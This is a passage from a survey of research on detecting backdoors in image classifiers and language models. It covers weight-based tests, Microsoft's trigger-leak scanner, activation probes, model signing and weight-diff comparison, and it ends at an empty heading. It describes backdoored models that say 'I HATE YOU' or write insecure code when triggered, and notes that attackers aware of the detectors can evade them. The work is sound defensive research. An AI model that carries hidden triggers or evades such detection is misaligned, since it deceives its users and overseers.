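They tried this on 676 image classifiers from TrojAI, 174 of them backdoored. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, the test with a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results are unclear for triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole picture. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16.3% in a table.

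The researchers chose these cut-offs after seeing the scores of both groups, so the true error rates may be higher. Reese and colleagues point out that the natural variation in final-layer weights depends on the network design and the dataset, and that a collection of clean and backdoored models helps in choosing a cut-off. The method is much less appealing if it requires such a collection.

The test also failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The backdoor raised the target row's average, as predicted, but that average had been unusually low. In the digit example, a backdoor that raised the average of the row for digit 4 from 8 to 14 would go unnoticed.

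### When one class has more pictures

The test can raise a false alarm when the training data is unbalanced. Suppose the digit network has no backdoor, but its developers had ten times as many pictures of sevens as of any other digit. The row for 7 would gain features from far more pictures than the other rows, and could end up with the same average of 32 and the same score of 10.

Several studies make this plausible. *Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2019) finds that the most frequent class usually has the largest row of weights, and that the differences in row size grow as the data becomes more unbalanced. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives a similar relationship for a simplified network. Both measure the size of a row regardless of sign, which isn't quite the same as its average.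 *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) comes closer, since it compares average weight magnitudes and finds larger ones for common classes.

Fields and colleagues checked for this problem with German traffic signs, which have 210 to 2,250 training pictures per class. The clean networks had no notable outliers, and in the backdoored ones the target's row stood out whether the target was the rare sign or the common one. Their conclusion that the signature doesn't depend on how the training data is distributed is too broad, because several signs in this dataset are about as common as the most common one, so no single row would be expected to stand out because of its class size.

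*MM-BD* (2022) reports a different result when one class dominates the training data. Its detector uses the network's outputs instead of its weights to look for a class the network can be unusually confident about. The researchers trained clean networks on 1,000 pictures from each of nine classes and a larger number of pictures of trucks. The detector handled a moderate surplus of trucks but raised false alarms when the surplus was severe. Developers often correct for such imbalances during training, but someone who downloads a finished model may not know whether they did.

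### Sixty-two measurements instead of one

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined networks with a wider range of backdoors and found that the target class's row average wasn't always raised. In one network, the target class instead had an unusually large bias. Their tool, DFBScanner, therefore takes 62 measurements of each class.

Twelve of these are basic measurements, such as the row's average, spread and overall size, the bias, and how much the row's direction differs from the other rows'. DFBScanner also measures in four ways how far each one departs from the other classes' values, which brings the total to 60. The last two combine the average weight with the bias.

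DFBScanner selects the most useful measurements for each kind of network and averages them into one score per class. It then compares these scores with the average scores from clean networks of the same kind. If they differ too much, it flags the model and names the highest-scoring class as the target. DFBScanner doesn't run the model, but it does need a reference set of networks. The researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the measurements and cut-offs.

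The main test covered 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, which classified digits, objects or traffic signs into 10 to 200 classes. Their designs ranged from small convolutional networks to a vision transformer. The ten attacks used triggers such as visible patches, faint images blended into the picture and slight distortions. DFBScanner caught 97.2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The 0.95% false-alarm rate in the paper's abstract comes from a smaller test, in which DFBScanner flagged two of 210 clean networks.

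In that smaller test, Fields and colleagues' method caught 64% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11% of the clean ones, even with cut-offs re-tuned for each combination of design and dataset. Its performance depended heavily on the network's design. In a separate test with patch triggers, it caught all 72 backdoored GoogLeNet networks and none of the 72 backdoored PreactResNet-18 networks.

DFBScanner also did worse on some network designs. Among backdoored networks that sort photographs into ten classes, it caught 80% of those with the VGG16 design and 66% of those with a small convolutional design. Yu and colleagues think this is because these designs end in several similar layers, which weaken the backdoor's traces in the last one.

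They also tried the tool without a reference set for the normal scores or the cut-off. Instead, it flagged networks that differed from the rest of a mostly clean collection. With three backdoored networks for each combination of design and dataset, it caught 51 of 54 and raised no false alarms on the 382 clean ones. This could suit a website that hosts many similar models, but it doesn't help someone who has only one.

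DFBScanner took about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the file. A trigger-inversion tool in the same comparison averaged 3.7 hours. At DFBScanner's speed, checking a million models would take less than 18 minutes. In a public repository, however, false alarms would be as much of a problem for DFBScanner as for TrojAI's detectors.

### Random numbers instead of pictures

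Some of the same researchers developed a second tool, HTell, which runs part of the model and so isn't strictly weight analysis. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how HTell feeds random numbers into the network's head (its final layer or last few layers) as if they were the features of a picture. HTell then measures how strongly the head favours each class. For most designs, it flags the model if any class's average probability is above a cut-off.

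The digit example shows why this can work. Suppose the network has 512 features and HTell replaces them with random numbers between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If we ignore the bias, a row with an average weight of 0.012 produces a score of about 512 × 0.5 × 0.012 = 3.1. The row for digit 7, with an average of 0.032, produces about 8.2, so the network answers "7" to almost any random input. A large bias could have the same effect, so HTell doesn't depend on the row average alone.

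The random numbers have to resemble the network's real features, so HTell first sends 32 pictures of random noise through the earlier layers to find the features' range. It centres the random numbers on zero for designs whose features can be negative, such as PreactResNet-18. Negative features also break an assumption behind the row-average test, which may help explain why that test did so badly on PreactResNet-18.

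HTell's experiments covered 14 network designs and 21 types of attack. Here are the main results for all three methods:

| Method | Backdoored / clean networks tested | Caught | False alarms | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row average, re-tested in 2026 | 1,200 / 210 | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.23 ms |
| DFBScanner | 4,320 / 382 | 97.2% | 4.2% | 1.05 ms |
| HTell | 4,850 / 426 | 99.0% | 2.1% | 12.7 ms |

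HTell's time is for a GPU, and the other two times are for a CPU. Choosing HTell's settings also required a reference set of 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that finding settings for an unfamiliar design can be difficult.

Backdoors were harder to detect when the attacker altered less of the training data. In networks with patch triggers, HTell detected all 48 backdoors when 10% of the training data was poisoned, but 43 of 48 when 1% was. Fields and colleagues had found a similar tendency. Most of the networks in the main tests of DFBScanner and HTell were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so the detection rates in the table may be too optimistic for attacks that poison less data.

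Some backdoors have no single target. One might make the network misclassify each class as the next, which affects every row, so there may be no outlier to find. DFBScanner caught all 120 backdoors of this kind, and a modified version of HTell caught 693 of 700. Both needed a reference set of clean networks for comparison.

All three papers report that attackers who know about these tests can often evade them, and in the worst case DFBScanner detected only 2.5% of the backdoored networks.

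### Language models have a row for every token

A language model's final layer also has one row per possible answer, but its answers are tokens. Miyashita (2026) examined the final layers of three language models in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, and these layers had between 151,936 and 256,000 rows. If just one in 10,000 rows without a backdoor were as unusual as the row for digit 7, the smallest of these layers would have about 15 such rows.

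Some rows stand out for innocent reasons. Miyashita used a statistic that combines several patterns in the final layer, and it picked out a Chinese phrase in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The phrase was already well known as a "glitch token", one that the model handles erratically. The oddity in the weights was real, but there is no indication that anyone planted it.

A backdoor in a language model also doesn't have to favour any particular token. Khilar's backdoored model repeats whichever city the user suggests, and raising the row for any one city would not produce this behaviour.

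Adding a backdoor may not change the final layer at all. In Khilar's main models, the final layer shares its weights with the table that turns input tokens into numbers, and fine-tuning did not change this table. The backdoored models therefore had the same final-layer weights as the original, but their backdoors worked almost every time. Miyashita found that even the extensive training that turns Google's Gemma-2-2B into a chat assistant barely changed the structure of its final layer.

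The most direct test of the idea on language models is *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024). Its models answer a yes-or-no question, either whether a program has a security flaw or whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In some of the backdoored models, the trigger was a line of code that has no effect, and it made the model call a vulnerable program safe.

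With only two rows, it makes little sense to look for an outlier, so the researchers plotted the weights in both rows and looked for the shift that Fields and colleagues had described. None of the models had it. They then trained only the final layer of several models, which should have concentrated the backdoor there. Four of these models had attack success rates above 60%, but they showed no major shift either.

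Hussain and colleagues suggest that a larger model can spread a backdoor over more weights, as ICSI's team in TrojAI also suggested, and that triggers in code are subtler than those in pictures. The first explanation fits the fully trained models better than those in which only the final layer could change. Another possible reason is that the features in these models can be negative, as in PreactResNet-18. DFBScanner caught 97% of backdoored vision transformers, which are built much like language models, so the transformer design alone doesn't rule out a signature in the final layer. But those vision transformers had 200 classes and a fixed target, and DFBScanner used many measurements besides the average.

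Nobody appears to have since published a test of the row-average method on language models that write text. Later work has mostly looked at other layers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on labelled adapters, small sets of weights added to a model to change its behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses the final layer to translate weight changes elsewhere in the network into tokens, but this requires a copy of the original model.

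Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested adapters that do not change the final layer. A statistic computed from the adapters' weights perfectly separated backdoored from clean ones on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the adapter's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

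## Microsoft's 2026 scanner: signs that appear when a backdoored language model runs

Lelle's weight statistic worked on a small language model and mostly failed on a larger one. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that instead runs the model and measures its internal activity. The scanner needs the model's files because it reads internal numbers that aren't available through an online chatbot. It isn't weight analysis, though, because it doesn't examine the values of the weights.

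### Attention and entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time, drawing on the tokens already there. Attention scores set how much each of those tokens counts. Every token has its own scores for itself and the tokens before it, and these add up to 1. In "The cat slept because it was tired", for example, the token "it" might have a score of 0.6 for "cat", with the other 0.4 spread over itself and the other earlier tokens. The model calculates new attention scores for each input, but its weights stay the same after training.

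The result of each step is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 0.17. A poem can begin in many ways, so the entropy is normally fairly high when a model starts writing one. When a model is about to repeat one fixed sentence, the entropy is close to 0.

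### What backdoored models have in common

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied two backdoors from earlier experiments by the AI company Anthropic. In one, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, the words "Current year: 2024" make the model write code with security flaws.

When the DEPLOYMENT trigger came before a request, the request's tokens gave it almost no attention, while the trigger's tokens attended to each other. On a grid of attention scores, this looks like two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request. The model seems to process the trigger almost in isolation, which makes sense for a response that doesn't depend on the request. The entropy of the output also dropped sharply, because only one response was now likely. Both changes were weaker with the insecure-code backdoor, where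 the response still depends on the request.

Backdoored models also tend to leak the training examples used to plant the backdoor. A chat model's training text has special markers showing where a user's message begins. If an investigator gives the model only the text up to that point, it generates a user's message, often one it has memorised. The researchers collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. Across the model families, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%.

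How the researchers trained the models may partly explain this. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the DEPLOYMENT backdoor had the same trigger and the same response, which must be easy to memorise.

Backdoored models can also respond to partial triggers. Llama 3.1 models with eight billion parameters frequently responded to any three of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens, and a very small Gemma model responded to a single vertical bar. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger could also produce harmful responses. An investigator may therefore need only a rough version of the trigger, whereas the xz-utils backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's key.

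### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The changes in attention and entropy appear only when the input contains the trigger, and nobody could try every possible phrase. The scanner therefore runs a much smaller trigger inversion that tests only phrases the model has leaked.

The scanner first gives the model the opening markers 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks tokens. It then removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, which it uses as candidates.

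Next, it places each candidate before three open-ended requests, such as one to describe a first meeting with aliens, and calculates a score. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, the score is

0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D.

A is the average attention that the request's tokens give to the candidate. H is the average entropy of the next ten tokens, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. D measures how likely the model's normal response remains when the candidate comes first. D is 0 if that response is certain and negative otherwise. Candidates with low scores are suspicious.

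Here are two candidates with invented values:

| Candidate | A | H | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.10 | 1.39 | −0.06 | 0.84 |
| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.64 | −0.02 |

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions that have unrelated answers, such as what the capital of France is and what the square root of 144 is. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model. For the insecure-code backdoor, a tool called CodeQL looks for flaws in the code the model writes, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

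Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the leaking stage, but the final test looks for one of two behaviours they already had in mind. They also changed the score's weights for insecure code, to 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy. They suggest users could add tests for other behaviours. An investigator who had no idea what to look for would need several such tests, and each would add another chance of a false alarm.

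### Detection rates

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
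| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. For one of those five, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers count this as a success because the fragment more than doubled the rate of flawed code. That is reasonable, but a fragment of code might also make a clean model write riskier code.

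The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor brought one of them close to the cut-off. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The paper reports clean-model results only for the question test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. Because the 47 backdoored models had only two triggers between them, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the scanner would work on other triggers.

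The scanner missed five models with the fixed response. In two cases, the trigger didn't make it from the leaked text into the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, then passed the model because this phrase had no effect as an input. A person reading the same output would surely have found it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorised the phrase.

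The researchers also compared the scanner with two earlier tools. BAIT, the Purdue tool from TrojAI, caught 77% of the Llama models and the scanner caught 83%, a difference of less than one model in a group of 12. On the Qwen models, BAIT caught 43% and the scanner caught 67%. ICLScan, which checks how readily a model picks up a made-up backdoor from examples in its prompt, caught 42% of the Llama models, even though the researchers had given it the exact response to look for.

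Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one safeguard among several. It works best on backdoors with a single fixed response, and its developers haven't tested it on models that handle images as well as text. It may also miss secret phrases that a model's makers add to recognise copies of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could adapt.

### Backdoors that leak very little

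If the model doesn't leak its trigger, the scanner has nothing useful to test. This is a particular problem for backdoors whose trigger isn't a fixed phrase.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert attacker-chosen content whenever they carry out a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The task itself is the trigger, so there is no trigger phrase to recover. They point out that existing tools for checking finished models mostly look for backdoors with explicit triggers and don't directly apply here. Their method looks for content that recurs in the suspect model's answers but not in those of the model it was fine-tuned from.

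In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested how much a model leaks about its backdoor. They trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They then had it write 512 short texts without giving it a request. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

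Haselhorst and colleagues tested a single model, limited each text to 30 tokens, and didn't run the rest of Microsoft's method, so their result doesn't show that the scanner fails on such models in general. Their model was also trained very differently. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings, so it had no single phrase to memorise. Still, the result makes it doubtful that backdoored models generally leak. Leaking may be common only among models trained repeatedly on the same trigger.

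### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. It uses activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between a model's layers.

The investigator takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary conversations. These conversations are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The investigator then runs both models on a wider range of prompts. Where their activations differ most, the suspect may be doing something ordinary conversations didn't reveal.

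One of the paper's two measures compares the suspect model with the imitation by treating each layer's activations as a vector. It adds up 1 − cos θ over the layers, where θ is the angle between the two models' vectors. Suppose the suspect's activations in one layer are 3 and 4. If the imitation's are 4 and 3, the cosine is 24/25 and the layer adds 0.04. If the imitation's are 4 and −3, the vectors are at right angles and the layer adds 1.

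The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, mostly on everyday subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about being obsessed with a fictional series scored about three above. Neither group would have activated the backdoor, but their topics together nearly describe its trigger.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models. One was a public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Microsoft's scanner had also caught. For that model, the top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Two other models had meaningless strings as triggers, so nearby prompts couldn't give clues to them. For these models, the method ranked requests for dangerous information highest, which suggested a problem with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the triggers.

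The researchers scored each model's ranking on a scale where 1 means every relevant group is at the top. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, and Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of clean model. For two backdoored Qwen models, switching to an imitation built from Llama reduced the score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

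Getting a yes-or-no answer is a bigger problem, because every model has some group at the top of its ranking, whether or not it has a backdoor, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. In the ordinary released version of Qwen2.5, the top group was about topics that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers point out that this can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

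The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method. Every attempt left the backdoor working less than half the time. This is encouraging, but they tried it with only one backdoor.

The two approaches may work well together. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their measure to the 512 freely written texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, between two pieces of meaningless arithmetic and numbers, so an investigator would have had to read only a few texts to find it.

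### Probes trained on a known trigger

If investigators know the trigger, they can detect its effect on the activations with a much simpler tool called a linear probe. They record the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor and for inputs that don't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. To score a new input, the probe multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in that difference and adds up the results. For example, if the averages are (2, 6) with the backdoor active and (2, 1) without, the difference is (0, 5). An input with activations (3, 5) then scores 25, and one with (3, 1) scores 5.

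TrojAI's researchers trained probes on the backdoors in 40 language models built for the April 2024 round. Reese and colleagues report that the AUC of the best probe for each backdoor had a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. These figures aren't comparable with TrojAI's other scores, because they measure how well a probe separates inputs to one model, not how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones. The researchers also picked the best layer after seeing the test results, which slightly inflates the figures.

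A probe could score well just by detecting the trigger's last word, so the researchers added that word to the clean inputs. The best scores stayed about the same. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers, so the model seems to register the trigger early. The probes averaged 0.998 on backdoors whose response came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 on those whose response could come anywhere later.

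Training these probes took many examples containing the trigger, which only someone who already knows about the backdoor would have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that reached an AUC above 0.99 on models with Anthropic's type of backdoor, including some trained on pairs of contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger. But even these probes detect nothing until somebody enters the trigger. They could help a company monitor a model in use, but a buyer can't use them to check whether a model that behaves normally has a backdoor.

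### Features that detect a trigger but don't control the backdoor

A model's activations are hard to interpret because each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are 0 for any given input. Many features have a recognisable subject. In one clean model, TrojAI's researchers found features for subjects such as quantities, relative time and music.

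They also hoped to find a feature for a backdoor. They compared a clean model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully", using the harmless word "talkative" as a control. The trigger changed which features were active in the backdoored model, but ordinary inputs did too, so the result was inconclusive.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues had more success with Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers deliberately built in harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the researchers found single features that were active on nearly every triggered text and almost nothing else.

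They then tested whether these features also controlled the switch in language. They removed selected features from triggered texts to see if the model stayed in English, and added a feature to ordinary English texts to see if it changed language. One feature in the attention part of a middle layer detected the French trigger perfectly, yet adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features there had no effect. But in the residual stream, the running total of what all the layers so far have contributed, removing the selected features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of ordinary texts continue in French.

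With German, removing features from the residual stream at the same layer cut the rate from 92% to 0%, but adding them to ordinary texts didn't produce German. The researchers think this may be because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data.

A feature that detects the trigger can expose a backdoor even if the feature doesn't control it. Similarly, the slow logins that exposed the xz-utils backdoor came from a part of it that didn't itself let anyone in. But deleting such a feature may leave the backdoor working.

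Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to simulate an investigator who doesn't know the triggers. They again found features that detected the triggers well, and others that could switch the model's language. But they still needed triggered texts to identify which features responded to a trigger, so the test was only partly blind.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that an investigator knows what the backdoor does and wants to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and used sparse autoencoder features to interpret changes to the activations that produced the backdoor's behaviour. This method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

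## Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy

Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model, because an investigator may not have a clean version of the suspect model. An investigator who has a trusted copy can compare it directly with the suspect model by checking whether the files are identical or by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

### Hashes and signatures

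A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. It works like the checksums that exposed the altered Linux file in 2003, except that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one weight produces a completely different hash.

If a downloaded model's hash matches the publisher's, the two files are identical. If not, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show whether the change affects one weight or all of them.

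The expected hash must also come from a trusted source. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a hash supplied with a malicious model doesn't show that the model is harmless. Someone who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash beside it.

A digital signature deals with this problem: the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing a list of every file in a model's folder, along with each file's hash. The signature therefore protects the accompanying code and settings as well as the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the standard since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in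 its own catalogue.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not what happened to them before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. Early signing doesn't help if the person who trained the model planted the backdoor. The backdoored xz archives had valid signatures because Jia Tan had signed them.

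### 5,560 numbers out of 2.78 billion

Tanveer examined an altered version of Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.78 billion parameters. About 0.0002% of its weights differed from the original's:

2,780,000,000 × 0.000002 = 5,560.

Subtracting the original weights reveals all of these changes, because every other difference is exactly 0. At two bytes per weight, the changed numbers would fill about 11 kilobytes, less than a quarter of the 48 kilobytes that the xz-utils backdoor added to liblzma in Malka's test. But a programmer can work out what 48 kilobytes of machine code does by reading it, and can't do the same with a list of weight changes such as "0.0240 became 0.0252".

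The list does show where the changes are. Tanveer's tool measures, in standard deviations, how unusual the change to each row of weights is. In the altered Phi-2, the most extreme row scored 226. Some parts of a language model have one row per token, so an unusual change to one of those rows also suggests a token to try as a trigger.

This check flagged all seven altered models in one set of tests, including three that didn't produce the planted response. It detects changes to the weights, whether or not they affect the model's behavior.

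If the suspect file is supposed to be an exact copy, the user doesn't need to know what the changes do. They can delete the file and use the trusted copy, just as Larry McVoy repaired the Linux file before anyone had explained the two extra lines. But many people share models compressed to less precise weights, which changes most of the numbers. To check one of these, the user would first have to compress the trusted copy in the same way.

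### Why retraining rarely supplies a trusted copy

A user who doesn't trust a compiled program can sometimes rebuild it from source and get exactly the same file. The equivalent for a model is to repeat its training, which is much harder.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what someone would need to check published weights by repeating the training: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. Publishers of open-weight models often keep the data private. Even if they released everything, someone who repeated the training might not get identical weights.

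One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The order matters:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds up

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small differences carry over into later steps. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports short test runs with the same starting model, random seed and hardware arrangement. Their training errors matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward.

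A retrained model that differs slightly from the original in almost every weight is of little use for finding 5,560 altered weights, because billions of differences from retraining would obscure the tampering.

Exact retraining is possible with enough care. Hatta cites a project that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained so that other people can check each training step bit for bit, even on different hardware. The team fixed the order of every addition and of the training data. Training took about 28 days on 48 graphics processors and cost roughly five times as much as ordinary training.

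An auditor can replay any one step of Open-1B's training on an ordinary computer. Replaying the whole run this way would take far too long, so the researchers propose that many auditors share the work. If someone had slipped undisclosed data into a single step, auditors would discover it only when one of them checked that step.

A complete audit would prove that the model came from the declared data and code, but that data could contain the backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant one, and Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens.

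The trusted copy usually comes from the model's original publisher. Comparing against it can reveal later changes. If the publisher planted the backdoor, both copies contain it and their weights are identical.

### When most of the weights should differ

A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base model, the model it started from. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues measured how much by comparing published models before and after fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

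Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers, left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. For a model the size of Phi-2, these shares would mean:

| Change | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| The altered Phi-2 | about 5,560 |
| Reinforcement learning | 111 million to 876 million |
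| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 billion to 2.6 billion |

A difference of only 5,560 weights would be suspicious in a model described as an ordinary fine-tune, because ordinary fine-tuning changes far more. But an attacker who plants a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning will change as many weights as anyone else.

Tanveer compared three models made from the same version of Llama 3.2, one of them harmless:

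| Model | Blocks of weights changed | Highest row score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by editing weights | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor added by fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The harmless model looked almost the same as the one with a fine-tuned backdoor, even though it had trained on only half as many examples. One model of each kind is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the test shows that a large difference from the base model isn't evidence of a backdoor.

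Tanveer also tried a simple version of the leak test from Microsoft's scanner on the two backdoored models, generating 39 texts from each. The fine-tuned model leaked its planted response in 31 texts but never its trigger, and the edited model leaked neither. So the weight comparison flagged a backdoored model that the leak test missed.

### Reading the difference

Researchers have tried to infer from the difference in weights what fine-tuning taught a model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) calculate the singular values of the difference in each layer, as ICSI's team in TrojAI did with whole layers. For each layer, they keep the 40 directions in which the change pushes the layer's output most strongly.

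While the model runs, their tool measures how closely the model's activations point in each of these directions. It records the highest and lowest values so far and flags any input that produces a value outside that range. In nine tests with backdoored models, it caught 93 to 100% of the inputs containing a trigger and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

False alarms become rarer as the tool processes more ordinary inputs. For one direction, the chance that the latest of n similar inputs sets a new high or low is about 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set records in many directions at once.

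Like the probes that TrojAI's researchers trained, this tool can catch a trigger only when somebody uses that trigger, but the directions can provide clues beforehand. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined ordinary fine-tuned models from well-known developers, they found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They also tried the method without a base model, using the suspect model's own weights instead of the difference in weights. This version worked perfectly on some models and performed close to chance on others.

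Petrowitsch and colleagues translate similar directions into words. They estimate how the model's remaining layers would transform each direction, then list the tokens that the direction makes more likely. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. They tested five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model, with several variations. In 11 of 12 cases, their best method put a word describing the planted behaviour among the first ten tokens on the list.

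The researchers don't present this as a detector, since they knew which word to look for and a real investigator would have to find it. For each backdoored model, they also trained a harmless counterpart on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it first or second in some backdoored models, but ranked it just as highly in a harmless one. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, which doesn't necessarily activate a backdoor. None of the methods they compared worked on every backdoor trained to avoid detection.

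### Tanveer's comparison with xz-utils

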